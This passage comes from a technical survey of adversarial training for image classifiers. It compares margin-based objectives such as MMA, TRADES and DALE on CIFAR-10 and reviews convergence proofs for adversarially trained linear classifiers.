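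Their stronger evidence is experimental. The loss at the attacked images fell steadily during training. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. So PGD rarely does much better by starting elsewhere, though they accept that gradient methods could miss isolated points with much higher loss. The training attack also could have been stronger. On the trained MNIST network, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 restarts lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

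The corrected theory has not produced a clearly better method in practice either. Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still performs better than their method on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling the signals between layers), and that current theory cannot explain why.

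## Objectives that enlarge the margin directly

PGD training applies the same ε to every training point. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that this value is usually arbitrary and that no single value suits all points, because some images are much more ambiguous than others. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with PGD at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm had 85.1% clean accuracy. At ε = 24/255, training failed and clean accuracy was 10.9%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

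Several groups have responded by changing the objective. Some measure each point's margin and increase it, while others keep ε fixed but change how much clean accuracy the defender gives up for robustness.

### Estimating the margin from the slope

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, set out to give deep networks a loss like that of an SVM. A network computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For a training point x with label y and some other class i, let g(x) be the score of y minus the score of i. The distance from x to the boundary between the two classes is the length of the shortest change δ for which g(x + δ) = 0. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a large network, so Elsayed and colleagues replace g with its straight-line approximation at x:

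g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + δ·∇g(x).

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the margin formula for linear classifiers applies, with the gradient ∇g(x) in place of w. The estimated distance is

|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖∗.

The large-margin loss compares the estimate with a target distance r and charges each training point

max{0, r − g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖∗}.

If a correctly labelled point is closer to the boundary than r, the penalty is the shortfall. At a mislabelled point g is negative, so the penalty is r plus the estimated distance back to the boundary. The full loss is the sum or maximum of these penalties over the other classes. Elsayed and colleagues also apply the formula to the outputs of hidden layers, which worked better in their tests than applying it to the input alone.

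The estimate fails when the slope at x differs greatly from the slope further away. For the earlier toy score, 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), the estimate at x = 0 is infinite, although the boundary is at 0.75. Smooth scores have the same problem. If s(x) = 1 − x², the score at x = 0.1 is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2, which gives an estimate of 4.95, but the boundary is only 0.9 away. The estimate can also be too low if the score drops steeply near x and then levels off. An underestimate only makes training enlarge the margin more than necessary, but an overestimate can switch off the penalty at a point that an attacker can still move across the boundary.

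Two details of the training make it doubtful that the loss controls the real distance. Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they compute each weight update, to save computation. The update therefore raises the score gap at x without accounting for the slope, and a network can widen all its gaps by scaling up its scores, without moving the boundary. They also set r to 200 or 1,000 on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in the maximum norm, so r cannot have been a realistic target.

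The reported gains were large. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, when the attacker computed the changes on a different network, a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss classified 67% of images correctly and the best large-margin network classified 90%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 0.1 was 33% with cross-entropy and 44% with the large-margin loss. Training with the large-margin loss took up to 60% longer, a much smaller increase than PGD training requires.

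These tests used only the one-step attack and a repeated version that starts at the original image. Both follow the slope at x, which the loss also measures, so a network that is flat around its inputs can do well on both the loss and the attacks while the boundary stays close. The size of ε is another reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, slightly less than 0.1, every network in Ding and colleagues' comparison, including those trained against PGD, fell below 10% accuracy under a much stronger set of attacks. Ding and colleagues also conclude that methods based on such local estimates, including this one, have not achieved strong robustness.

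### Training at the nearest boundary point

Ding and colleagues' alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, uses an attack to look for the boundary. For a correctly labelled point x, the shortest successful perturbation δ* is the shortest change that gives x another label, and its length is the margin of x. MMA training minimises the sum of

max{0, d_max − margin(x)}

over the correctly labelled points, plus a multiple of the ordinary loss on the mislabelled ones. The cap d_max stops the method from spending effort on points that are already far from the boundary.

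To minimise this sum, the defender only needs to lower the loss at x + δ*, even though the margin is itself the result of a search that depends on the weights. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the score gap at that point from 0 to a. The point now lies on the correct side, and the boundary has moved away from x by about a/‖∇g‖∗, with the gradient taken at x + δ*. The large-margin loss uses the same ratio, but here the ratio estimates only a tiny movement of the boundary, so the straight-line approximation is reliable.

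In the earlier two-point example, the classifier w = (0.6, 0.8) gave the training point (1, 0) a margin of 0.6. The nearest boundary point is (0.64, −0.48). Adding a tenth of that point to w raises the score at the boundary point by 0.064. Since w has length 1, the predicted margin from the ratio is 0.664. The new weights are (0.664, 0.752), and the actual margin is 0.662.

The exact gradient formula requires δ* to be unique, and the loss and the norm to have continuous second derivatives near it. A matrix built from those derivatives must also be invertible. ReLU networks and the maximum norm violate the smoothness conditions. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that, if δ* is unique, moving the weights in some direction lowers the loss at x + δ* and thereby raises the margin. As in Danskin's theorem, uniqueness matters because a step that pushes away one of two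 equally close boundary points can bring the other closer.

In practice, an attack has to find δ*. Ding and colleagues run PGD with a budget stored for that training point, then search along the line from x through the result until they find where the label flips. They store the distance from x to that place as the point's budget for next time, so each point has its own ε, which changes as the network does. The search follows only one direction, so it may miss a shorter route and overestimate the margin. Flatness was a problem here too, because training on the boundary points alone left the network with so little slope around its inputs that PGD had difficulty finding δ*. Ding and colleagues had to mix in the ordinary loss on unmodified images to restore some slope.

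They also use the idea to explain the effect of training with a fixed ε. If ε equals a point's margin, lowering the worst score-gap loss in the ball raises the margin. If ε is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. Suppose the score along the attack direction is 1 − t after a move of length t, so the margin is 1. The defender trains at ε = 2, where the score is −1. An update that changes the score to 0.4 − 0.5t lowers the training loss, because the score at t = 2 rises to −0.6, but it also reduces the margin to 0.8.

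To look for this effect, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images under the Euclidean norm. After PGD training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had estimated margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. The failed run at 24/255 also fits the explanation, since the same training reached 58.4% clean accuracy when they raised ε gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

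In their main test, they attacked each CIFAR-10 image 320 times, using PGD from random starts on the network itself and on 31 others. An image counted as correct only if every attack failed. The table gives some of the percentages and includes TRADES, a method described below, for comparison. The number after each method except TRADES is its training ε or d_max, in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
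|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| PGD, 16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| MMA, 12 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| MMA, 32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

MMA training was much less sensitive to its distance setting than PGD training was. With d_max = 32/255, it still produced an accurate network, even though robustness at that distance was not achievable. At the usual budget, TRADES was almost six points ahead of MMA. Ding and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images, and it found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

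### Stopping the attack early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep the fixed ε-ball but train on milder examples inside it. They worry that PGD, by maximising the loss, can push an image far into another class's region, forcing the network to fit two overlapping classes. They checked this on a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The outputs of one later layer were clearly separated by class for ordinary images but heavily mixed for PGD examples.

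Friendly adversarial training looks for the adversarial example with the lowest loss among those that the network mislabels by some chosen amount. It approximates this by running PGD until the label flips and then taking τ more steps, where τ is usually between 0 and 3. If the label never flips, PGD runs all its steps as usual. The network therefore trains on each image roughly at its decision boundary or at the edge of the ε-ball, whichever PGD reaches first. This is close to MMA training for points with small margins, but it isn't designed to push any margin beyond ε.

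The accompanying theorem shows that the share of inputs an ideal attacker can get mislabelled is at most the average ordinary loss plus the average loss on the friendly examples. The bound holds because the loss is assumed to be at least 1 on any mislabelled input, so even the mildest adversarial example contributes at least 1. However, PGD sometimes misses adversarial examples that exist, and the bound does not cover those.

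On CIFAR-10, with a large network and a training ε of 8/255, friendly training reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with published figures of 87.3% and 45.8% for standard PGD training. The milder examples also let Zhang and colleagues train at a larger ε of 16/255, which gave 87.0% clean accuracy and 49.9% robust accuracy. Early stopping saves computation too, since most images need only a few attack steps at the beginning of training.

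Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy. Their result improves on PGD training, but Elsayed and colleagues report 95% clean accuracy for a similar type of network, which is more than five points higher. Zhang and colleagues also measured robustness against only PGD and one other gradient-based attack, and they copied several of the baseline figures from earlier papers.

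### A separate term for label changes

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has one term for ordinary mistakes and another for label changes within the ε-ball:

minimise over θ: average of [ loss(θ; x, y) + β · max { KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } ].

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes at x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, adds up p_k(x)·log(p_k(x)/p_k(x′)) over all classes k. It is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The defender chooses β, and a larger β puts more weight on keeping the output stable.

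Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at the worst x′. PGD training uses only the loss on the attacked input, which is −log 0.6 = 0.51. TRADES adds the clean loss of 0.11 to β times the divergence between the two outputs, which is 0.23, for a total of 1.46 when β = 6. The divergence doesn't depend on the correct label, so minimizing it favors a constant output whether or not that output is correct. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 everywhere in the ball, the divergence is zero, and only the clean loss trains the network to correct its mistake.

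Zhang and colleagues list the original CIFAR-10 results for TRADES next to their own. In the original results, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%. When Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES at β = 6 with friendly examples, which are made by stopping the attack early, clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher (86.6%) and robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower (56.0%).

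Stronger attacks reduced the original figure, but much of the robustness remained. Ding and colleagues tested a published TRADES network with the same clean accuracy, 84.9%, and it was still 52.9% accurate under their 320 attacks per image.

### Clean accuracy as a constraint

With TRADES, the defender has to guess which β will give acceptable clean accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, let the defender state the requirement and leave the weight to the training procedure:

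minimise the average robust loss, subject to: average clean loss ≤ ρ.

Their method also replaces the search for a single worst perturbation. For each item, introduce a ceiling t and minimise the average ceiling, subject to loss(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ t for every permitted δ. This problem is called semi-infinite because it has finitely many weights but infinitely many constraints. The standard treatment attaches a non-negative price λ(δ) to each constraint and minimises

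t + ∫ λ(δ)·[loss(θ; x + δ, y) − t] dδ.

Since t can be any number, the minimum is finite only if the multipliers λ integrate to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution over perturbations, and t cancels. This leaves the average loss under λ, which the imaginary attacker maximises by choosing λ. The average is linear in λ even when the loss is a complicated function of δ.

If the loss is square-integrable, a best distribution has the form

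λ*(δ) = max{0, loss(θ; x + δ, y) − μ} / κ,

where μ is a cutoff and κ makes the total probability 1. Perturbations with a loss below μ get no weight. Suppose there are only four perturbations, with losses 0, 1, 2 and 3. With μ = 0 their probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the average loss is 2.33. With μ = 1 the average is 2.67, and with μ = 2 all the weight falls on the worst perturbation and the average is 3.

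The example shows a limit to the equivalence that Robey and colleagues present between the distributional problem and the original one. The average loss over a spread-out distribution reaches the maximum only if the loss is at its maximum across a whole region. Otherwise, the average only approaches the maximum as the distribution narrows. Their algorithm, DALE (dual adversarial learning), sets μ = 0, which they describe as over-smoothed, so the equivalence does not apply to what the algorithm computes.

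DALE samples perturbations by taking gradient steps on the logarithm of the loss, with random noise added at each step. Without the noise, the steps are those of PGD, because the logarithm does not change the sign of the gradient. After each pass through the data, DALE also updates a multiplier ν, which is the current weight on the clean loss:

ν ← max{0, ν + step size × (average clean loss − ρ)}.

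While the clean loss is above ρ, ν grows and training concentrates on ordinary images. Once the clean loss falls below ρ, ν shrinks and training shifts to the robust loss. Robey and colleagues plot one training run in which ν rose for several epochs until the network met the constraint, and then declined.

A theorem supports this scheme by showing that, with enough training data, some solution of the problem with ν has a clean loss at most slightly above ρ on new inputs and an objective value close to the best possible. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that the loss is convex in the network's output, and that the average clean and robust losses on the training data reliably predict those on new data. For deep networks, Robey and colleagues cite only growing evidence that the last assumption holds for the robust loss. The theorem also concerns exact solutions, which gradient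 training may not find.

On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 (a medium-sized image network) and ε = 8/255, they report these percentages:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |

A looser limit on the clean loss makes the network more robust, as intended, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports the same pattern for the larger ResNet-50. The evidence for adjusting ν during training is weaker. Robey and colleagues attribute the strong robust accuracy to this adjustment, and no fixed weight they tried gained the last 1% or 2%. But the network with ν fixed at 0.1 beat the one with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. The adjustment's clearer benefit is that the defender can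 set a limit on the clean loss instead of trying several weights.

### The comparison under AutoAttack

Most of the gains above are only one or two percentage points under PGD, and differences that small may disappear under a different attack. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Alignment*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, averaged three runs for each, and attacked the networks at ε = 8/255 with both PGD and AutoAttack, the standard suite of stronger attacks. The methods included MART, a relative of TRADES that puts extra weight on misclassified examples, and their own method, RAAT.

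| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 10-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.9 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| TRADES | 79.7 | 52.1 | 47.6 |
| MART | 77.9 | 53.6 | 46.7 |
| RAAT | 83.7 | 54.6 | 47.9 |

MART's lead of almost two points over PGD training disappears under AutoAttack. Other small advantages might disappear too, such as DALE's over TRADES, which was about two points at most in the earlier table, and friendly training's over PGD training, which was 0.3 points at the same ε. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons include neither DALE nor friendly training.

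TRADES still leads PGD training by 0.9 points in robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, with the same network, it was slightly worse than PGD training on both measures. Its original advantage therefore looks small and dependent on the data set.

MMA training fared worst. Wang and colleagues report 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. These figures come from earlier publications and a slightly different network, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, the network alone is unlikely to explain a deficit of more than nine points against PGD training, and the CIFAR-100 figures show the same pattern of high clean accuracy and low robustness. Ding and colleagues ran 320 attacks on each image, but all were versions of PGD, and repeating PGD from more starting points does not necessarily expose a weakness that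 a different kind of attack can find.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a reason for the low robustness. They cut the training ε to a tenth of its usual value, or to zero, for the training images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could flip. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and with a suitable small ε clean accuracy improved. When they cut ε for all the other images instead, robust accuracy fell sharply. MMA training reduces ε for every point whose margin is below the usual budget, including many that are not very close to the boundary, which may be why it loses robustness. RAAT reduces ε only for the points nearest the boundary. It also penalizes inconsistent outputs for altered versions of the same image, so the smaller ε may not explain all of its 1.2-point gain over PGD training under AutoAttack.

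## Proofs about how fast the loop reaches a margin

So far, every comparison of training methods for neural networks has depended on which attack the researchers ran. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the worst point in each ε-ball, so we can prove how long the loop takes to reach a given margin. Most of the theorems below assume that some linear classifier separates the training data with a margin of γ > 0, that the attack always finds the worst point, and that distances are Euclidean. Even under these assumptions, the loop can need anywhere from a few dozen updates to more rounds than any computer could run.

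### Random noise in place of attacks

A defender could skip the attack and add noisy copies of the training points instead. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019) studies how many points the defender must add before every linear separator of the enlarged training set has a positive margin on the original points. It considers every separator because a learner without a margin rule might return any of them, including one that touches a training point.

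With d features, the defender needs at least d + 1 added points, wherever they go. If the defender places them perfectly, d + 1 points are also enough to force the full margin γ, but this requires already knowing the maximum-margin boundary. In the plane, for example, the defender can put three points on the maximum-margin line in the order plus, minus, plus. Any line that keeps both plus points on one side and the minus point on the other (touching is allowed) must run through all three.

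If the added points must stay within a fixed distance of the training data, the defender may need to add at least one point for every training point. Rajput and colleagues show this with a class whose points lie on a steep parabola. The tangent at each point stays far from the other points, so a separator can touch any training point that the defender has skipped.

Random noise is much less efficient. Suppose the defender adds N points in total, each a training point shifted by a distance r in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − p, the margin that this guarantees is at most

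r · √( (2 ln N + 2 ln(1/p)) / d ).

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, the guaranteed margin is at most 0.11r with a million noisy copies and p = 0.01. Raising this limit to 0.5r would take more than 10^164 copies.

This is because in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. If we slide the maximum-margin boundary towards the nearest plus point until it touches a noisy copy, it still separates the data, and its distance from the training point is at most the largest shift that any copy made perpendicular to the boundary. A typical copy shifts by r/√d in that direction, or 0.018r for these images, and even the largest of a million shifts is only about 0.1r.

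The defender can do better with noise much larger than γ, because most of a large random shift runs parallel to the boundary and does not carry the copy across it. Rajput and colleagues prove that about d² copies of each training point guarantee a margin of a fixed fraction of γ if r is a suitable multiple of γ·√(d/ln N), where N is now the number of copies per point. For a separable set of 50,000 images of this size, that means about 472 billion copies in total. With r = 6.9γ, these copies would guarantee a margin of γ/8, provided that an unspecified constant in the theorem is not very large. The noise cannot grow much further, though. Rajput and colleagues show that for a training set of two points, once r exceeds about 15γ√d, a moderate number of copies will almost certainly make the data inseparable.

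### A refit rule that accepts any separator

An attack aims its added points at the current classifier's weaknesses, so we might expect it to need far fewer of them. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that this depends on the refit rule. Their first theorem is about a loop that keeps every adversarial example it has ever found and, in each round, returns some linear separator of all the points. The training set has just two points, γv with label plus and −γv with label minus, where v is a vector of length 1. For any m up to ε, the loop can go on returning classifiers with a margin of at most m for

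½ · exp( c(d − 1)m² / (γ + m)² )

rounds, where c is a positive constant that the theorem does not specify.

To see why, write each classifier as a vector w of length 1. It has a margin of exactly m if its component along v is m/γ, and the rest of w can point in any direction perpendicular to v. The attack on w moves the plus point to γv − εw. A later classifier w′ with the same margin gives this adversarial example a score of

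m − ε(w·w′),

which is positive as long as w·w′ is below m/ε. The learner can therefore satisfy all the old adversarial examples without improving its margin, simply by choosing a direction far enough from all its earlier ones. The number of rounds this can last is the number of directions that fit on a sphere with a minimum angle between every pair. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a spherical code.

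With γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and m = 0.6, as in the earlier worked round, the only such classifiers in two dimensions are (0.6, 0.8) and its mirror image. In three dimensions, the parts perpendicular to v lie on a circle and must be a little over 52 degrees apart, so six fit. In four dimensions, these parts lie on an ordinary sphere, which has room for at least twelve, at the corners of an icosahedron.

After that the number grows exponentially, for the same reason that noise is inefficient. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a huge number of them can meet the minimum angle. A rough count of random vectors shows that c can be at least 1/4. With 3,072 features, the learner could then stay at half the achievable margin for more than 10³⁶ rounds.

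The theorem shows that a classifier can fit every adversarial example found so far and still have a small margin. It also limits the value of RAD's guarantee, which applies only once the loop has stopped. However, no practical learner tries to find the worst separator available, and an SVM would have a margin of γ on this training set from the start.

### The adversarial perceptron

The perceptron is an early learning algorithm for linear classifiers. It starts with w = 0 and goes through the training points, and whenever it finds a point with a score of zero or less, it adds yx to w. Charles and colleagues add an attack to this algorithm. Their version looks at the worst input in the ε-ball around each training point, and if that input has a score of zero or less, it makes the update

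w ← w + yx − ε·w/‖w‖.

This adds the attacked input, multiplied by its label. (For the first update, when w = 0, the last term is zero.) If no training point is longer than 1 and ε is less than γ, the algorithm makes at most

((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

updates, and then has a margin of at least ε.

The proof compares two quantities. Let w* be the vector of length 1 that achieves the margin γ. The first quantity is w·w*, which measures progress towards w*. Since the attack can lower the score under w* by at most ε, w* still gives every attacked input a score of at least γ − ε. Each update therefore raises w·w* by at least γ − ε, and after T updates

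w·w* ≥ T(γ − ε).

The second quantity is the length of w. The algorithm makes an update only when w gives the attacked input a score of zero or less, so the vector it adds never points in the same general direction as w. This vector has length at most 1 + ε, so the squared length of w grows by at most (1 + ε)² per update. After T updates

‖w‖ ≤ √T · (1 + ε).

Because w* has length 1, w·w* is at most ‖w‖. Combining the two inequalities gives T(γ − ε) ≤ √T·(1 + ε), and rearranging gives the bound.

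With γ = 0.5, the algorithm needs at most 25 updates for ε = 0.25, 841 for ε = 0.45 and 22,201 for ε = 0.49. This limit rises steeply as ε approaches γ, the largest achievable margin. The defender usually doesn't know γ, and if they set ε at or above it, the algorithm never stops.

The number of features does not appear in the bound. The perceptron also discards each adversarial example after using it once, while the loop that can take 10³⁶ rounds keeps them all. The perceptron's advantage is that each update changes its existing weights by a limited amount and makes some progress towards w*.

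The limit on the number of updates does not depend on the quality of the attack either. The proof only requires each attacked input to lie in the ε-ball and have a score of zero or less. With a weak attack, the algorithm still stops within this limit, but the margin may be smaller than ε.

### Gradient descent on the logistic loss

PGD training takes one gradient step after each attack, and Charles and colleagues analyse the linear version of this method with the logistic loss. The robust loss has a kink at w = 0, and the standard theory for convex functions with kinks promises only that the loss falls in proportion to 1/√t after t steps. They prove a faster rate. If training starts at w = 0, takes a first step of size 1 and then uses a small enough constant step size η, the average robust loss after t steps is at most

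1/t + ( 1/4 + ln(t)²/(γ − ε)² ) / ( η(t − 1) ).

Apart from constants and the factor involving γ − ε, plain gradient descent lowers the ordinary loss at the same rate.

The proofs derive a margin from the loss using the fact that an input with a score of zero has a logistic loss of ln 2. If the average robust loss over n training points is at most (ln 2)/n, no single point can have a robust loss above ln 2, so every point has a margin of at least ε.

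The number of steps this takes is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε). Charles and colleagues describe it as growing slightly faster than the square of 1/(γ − ε), ignoring other factors. However, the largest step size their theorem allows also shrinks as ε approaches γ, so the bound grows at least as fast as the cube. The bound can also be very loose. With 100 training points, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, it first guarantees the margin after about 1.7 million steps, compared with 25 updates for the perceptron. Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, which attacks one randomly chosen training point per step. That guarantee holds with high probability and applies to the average of the weights over all steps.

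They compared plain training with adversarial training at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Iris, a data set of flower measurements, using two species that a linear classifier can separate with γ ≈ 1.22. The adversarial versions quickly reached a margin of ε and then improved slowly, while plain training took much longer to reach the same margins. Adversarial training even lowered the ordinary training loss faster. Results on an artificial two-dimensional data set were similar. These experiments support the theory for moderate budgets, but the largest ε on Iris was only about 60% of γ, so they don't test the range where the bounds grow quickly.

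### Where the speed-up comes from

A single training point is enough to show the difference between plain and adversarial training. Let x = (1, 0) with label plus, start from w = (0, 5), and use a step size of 1, with ε = 0.9 for adversarial training. The best boundary has w along the first axis, so the second weight is an error that training has to overcome.

| Steps | Plain: weights | Plain: margin | Adversarial: weights | Adversarial: margin |
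|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 5) | 0 | (0, 5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.50, 5) | 0.10 | (0.99, 4.11) | 0.23 |
| 3 | (1.17, 5) | 0.23 | (2.22, 2.62) | 0.65 |
| 5 | (1.60, 5) | 0.31 | (2.70, 1.78) | 0.84 |
| 7 | (1.92, 5) | 0.36 | (2.95, 1.29) | 0.92 |

Adversarial training passes a margin of 0.9 at step 7, while plain training takes about 30,450 steps. Because the second feature of x is zero, plain gradient descent never changes the second weight and has to make the first one large enough to outweigh it. The first weight must reach 10.3, but when it is a, each step adds only 1/(1 + e^a), so the steps shrink exponentially as it grows. The attack changes the second feature, so adversarial training also shrinks the second weight. The attack also keeps the loss high, which prevents the steps from becoming tiny.

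The paper by Charles and colleagues has a theorem about this same example, but the number of steps in it is wrong. For a margin of 0.5, it claims that plain training needs more than 22,000 steps, when a direct calculation gives 19. The proof treats ε/√(1 − ε²) as if it were at least 1/(1 − ε), which is false. Without this mistake, the argument shows that plain training from (0, k) needs at least

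exp( kε/√(1 − ε²) ) − 1

steps to reach a margin of ε. For k = 5, this is about 17 steps for a margin of 0.5 and 30,445 for 0.9, close to the true numbers. The number of steps is still exponential in the size of the bad starting weight, so their general point survives. The bibliography dblp lists the paper only as a preprint.

The example also overstates the advantage of adversarial training because the initial weights are so bad. From w = 0, plain gradient descent reaches the maximum margin on this point in one step. Plain training from (0, 5) is slow mainly because its steps shrink. If we rescale every step to length 1, it reaches a margin of 0.9 in 11 steps without any attack.

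For linear classifiers, training on attacks is only one way to reach a large margin quickly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, note that earlier work had proved a rate similar to that of adversarial training for normalised gradient descent, which rescales its steps. Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, also prove rates for plain gradient descent with an aggressive schedule of step sizes. The exponentially slow rate applies to plain training with constant step sizes.

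### Which separator training approaches

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. Once a classifier labels everything correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under plain gradient descent this direction approaches that of the SVM, the separator with the largest Euclidean margin. The loss has no explicit margin term, so researchers call this tendency an implicit bias of the algorithm.

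In the version of their paper published in 2020, Li, Fang and colleagues show that adversarial training with a Euclidean budget below γ approaches the same separator and can do so much faster than plain training. Over T steps, the error in direction shrinks like 1/log T with plain training and can shrink roughly like 1/√T with adversarial training. To get the faster rate, the defender has to fix T in advance and choose the budget ε so that γ − ε also shrinks roughly like 1/√T. That requires knowing γ almost exactly, and computing γ for a linear classifier usually means finding the best separator too.

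If ε is larger than γ, the robust loss instead has a minimum at finite weights, and minimising it is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of w.

For attacks in other norms, adversarial and plain training approach different separators. Li, Fang and colleagues prove that the direction of w approaches the one that maximises, over all w of Euclidean length 1, the smallest value of

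y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗

over the training points. This is the largest Euclidean margin that remains after the attacker has made the worst change. The resulting separator has a margin above ε in the attack's norm, but it need not have the largest such margin.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give an example with two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labeled plus, and an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 0.25. Plain gradient descent approaches the direction (0.894, 0.447), which has a maximum-norm margin of 0.417. Adversarial training approaches (1, 0), which has a maximum-norm margin of 0.5, the largest possible for these points.

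A defender can also get this result by changing the optimiser. Faghri and colleagues combine earlier results to show that, on separable data, plain training with coordinate descent approaches the separator with the largest maximum-norm margin. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step. On the two points above, the first weight always has the steepest slope, so coordinate descent finds the best direction in one step from w = 0. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the separator with the largest Euclidean-norm margin, and a version that uses only the signs of the slopes does so for the Manhattan norm. Changing the optimiser avoids the computation needed for attacks and the need to choose ε, but the result covers only where training ends up, not how long it takes.

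### Large steps and maximum-norm attacks

According to Feng and Paudice, the earlier convergence proof for maximum-norm attacks needed step sizes exponentially small in √d, far smaller than those used in practice. They prove that if the data remain separable under attack, gradient descent from w = 0 approaches the same separator with any constant step size. The error in direction shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiple of ln ln t/ln t, and their example with two data points shows that no faster rate holds in general.

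Convergence is very slow. On those two points, the formula suggests that the direction is still about 11 degrees off after a million steps. But a classifier that far off already has a maximum-norm margin of about 0.46, well above the budget of 0.25, so the defender can meet the margin constraint before the classifier converges to the best separator.

In plain logistic regression with large steps, the loss may go up and down at first but eventually only falls. Feng and Paudice show that under maximum-norm attacks, the robust loss may rise infinitely often. They also show that no single convergence rate holds for all data sets. For any sufficiently large number of steps T, they construct a separable training set on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size.

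The perceptron proof helps explain this. A maximum-norm change of size ε can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a single attack can produce a huge update when d is very large. Feng and Paudice's construction has a single training point with one large feature and 16T⁴ tiny ones. For T = 100, that is about 1.6 billion features, and the perceptron argument with ε = 1 would allow about 1.6 billion updates. Their result rules out a guarantee that ignores the number of features, but it has little bearing on typical images. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74.

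### What is proved for nonlinear classifiers

None of the bounds on the number of rounds carries over to ordinary neural networks. The perceptron proof depends on a fixed w* that gives every attacked input a positive score, and on updates that add the attacked input directly to the weights. In a nonlinear network, the effect of an update depends on all the other weights. The attack may also fail to find the worst point.

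Rajput and colleagues extend their results on added points to classifiers they call respectful. When several points with the same label fit inside a small ball, a respectful classifier must give that label to the whole region they enclose. Linear separators are respectful, and so is the nearest-neighbour rule if the ball is small enough. To guarantee a positive margin for every respectful classifier, the defender may need to surround each training point with d + 1 added points, where d is the number of features, like the corners of a triangle around a point in the plane. For 50,000 images with 3,072 features, that is about 154 million added points.

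They cite evidence that deep networks often keep the same label along a straight line between two images of one class. This does not show that networks are respectful. If a network has an adversarial example inside the region enclosed by the added points, it violates the condition and the theorem does not apply to it.

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao and colleagues (2019) prove that adversarial training brings a very wide network's loss under the training attack close to the best achievable robust loss. Unlike the linear theorems, this result covers the optimisation of a nonlinear network. But, as with PGD training in general, a low loss under the training attack does not guarantee a margin.

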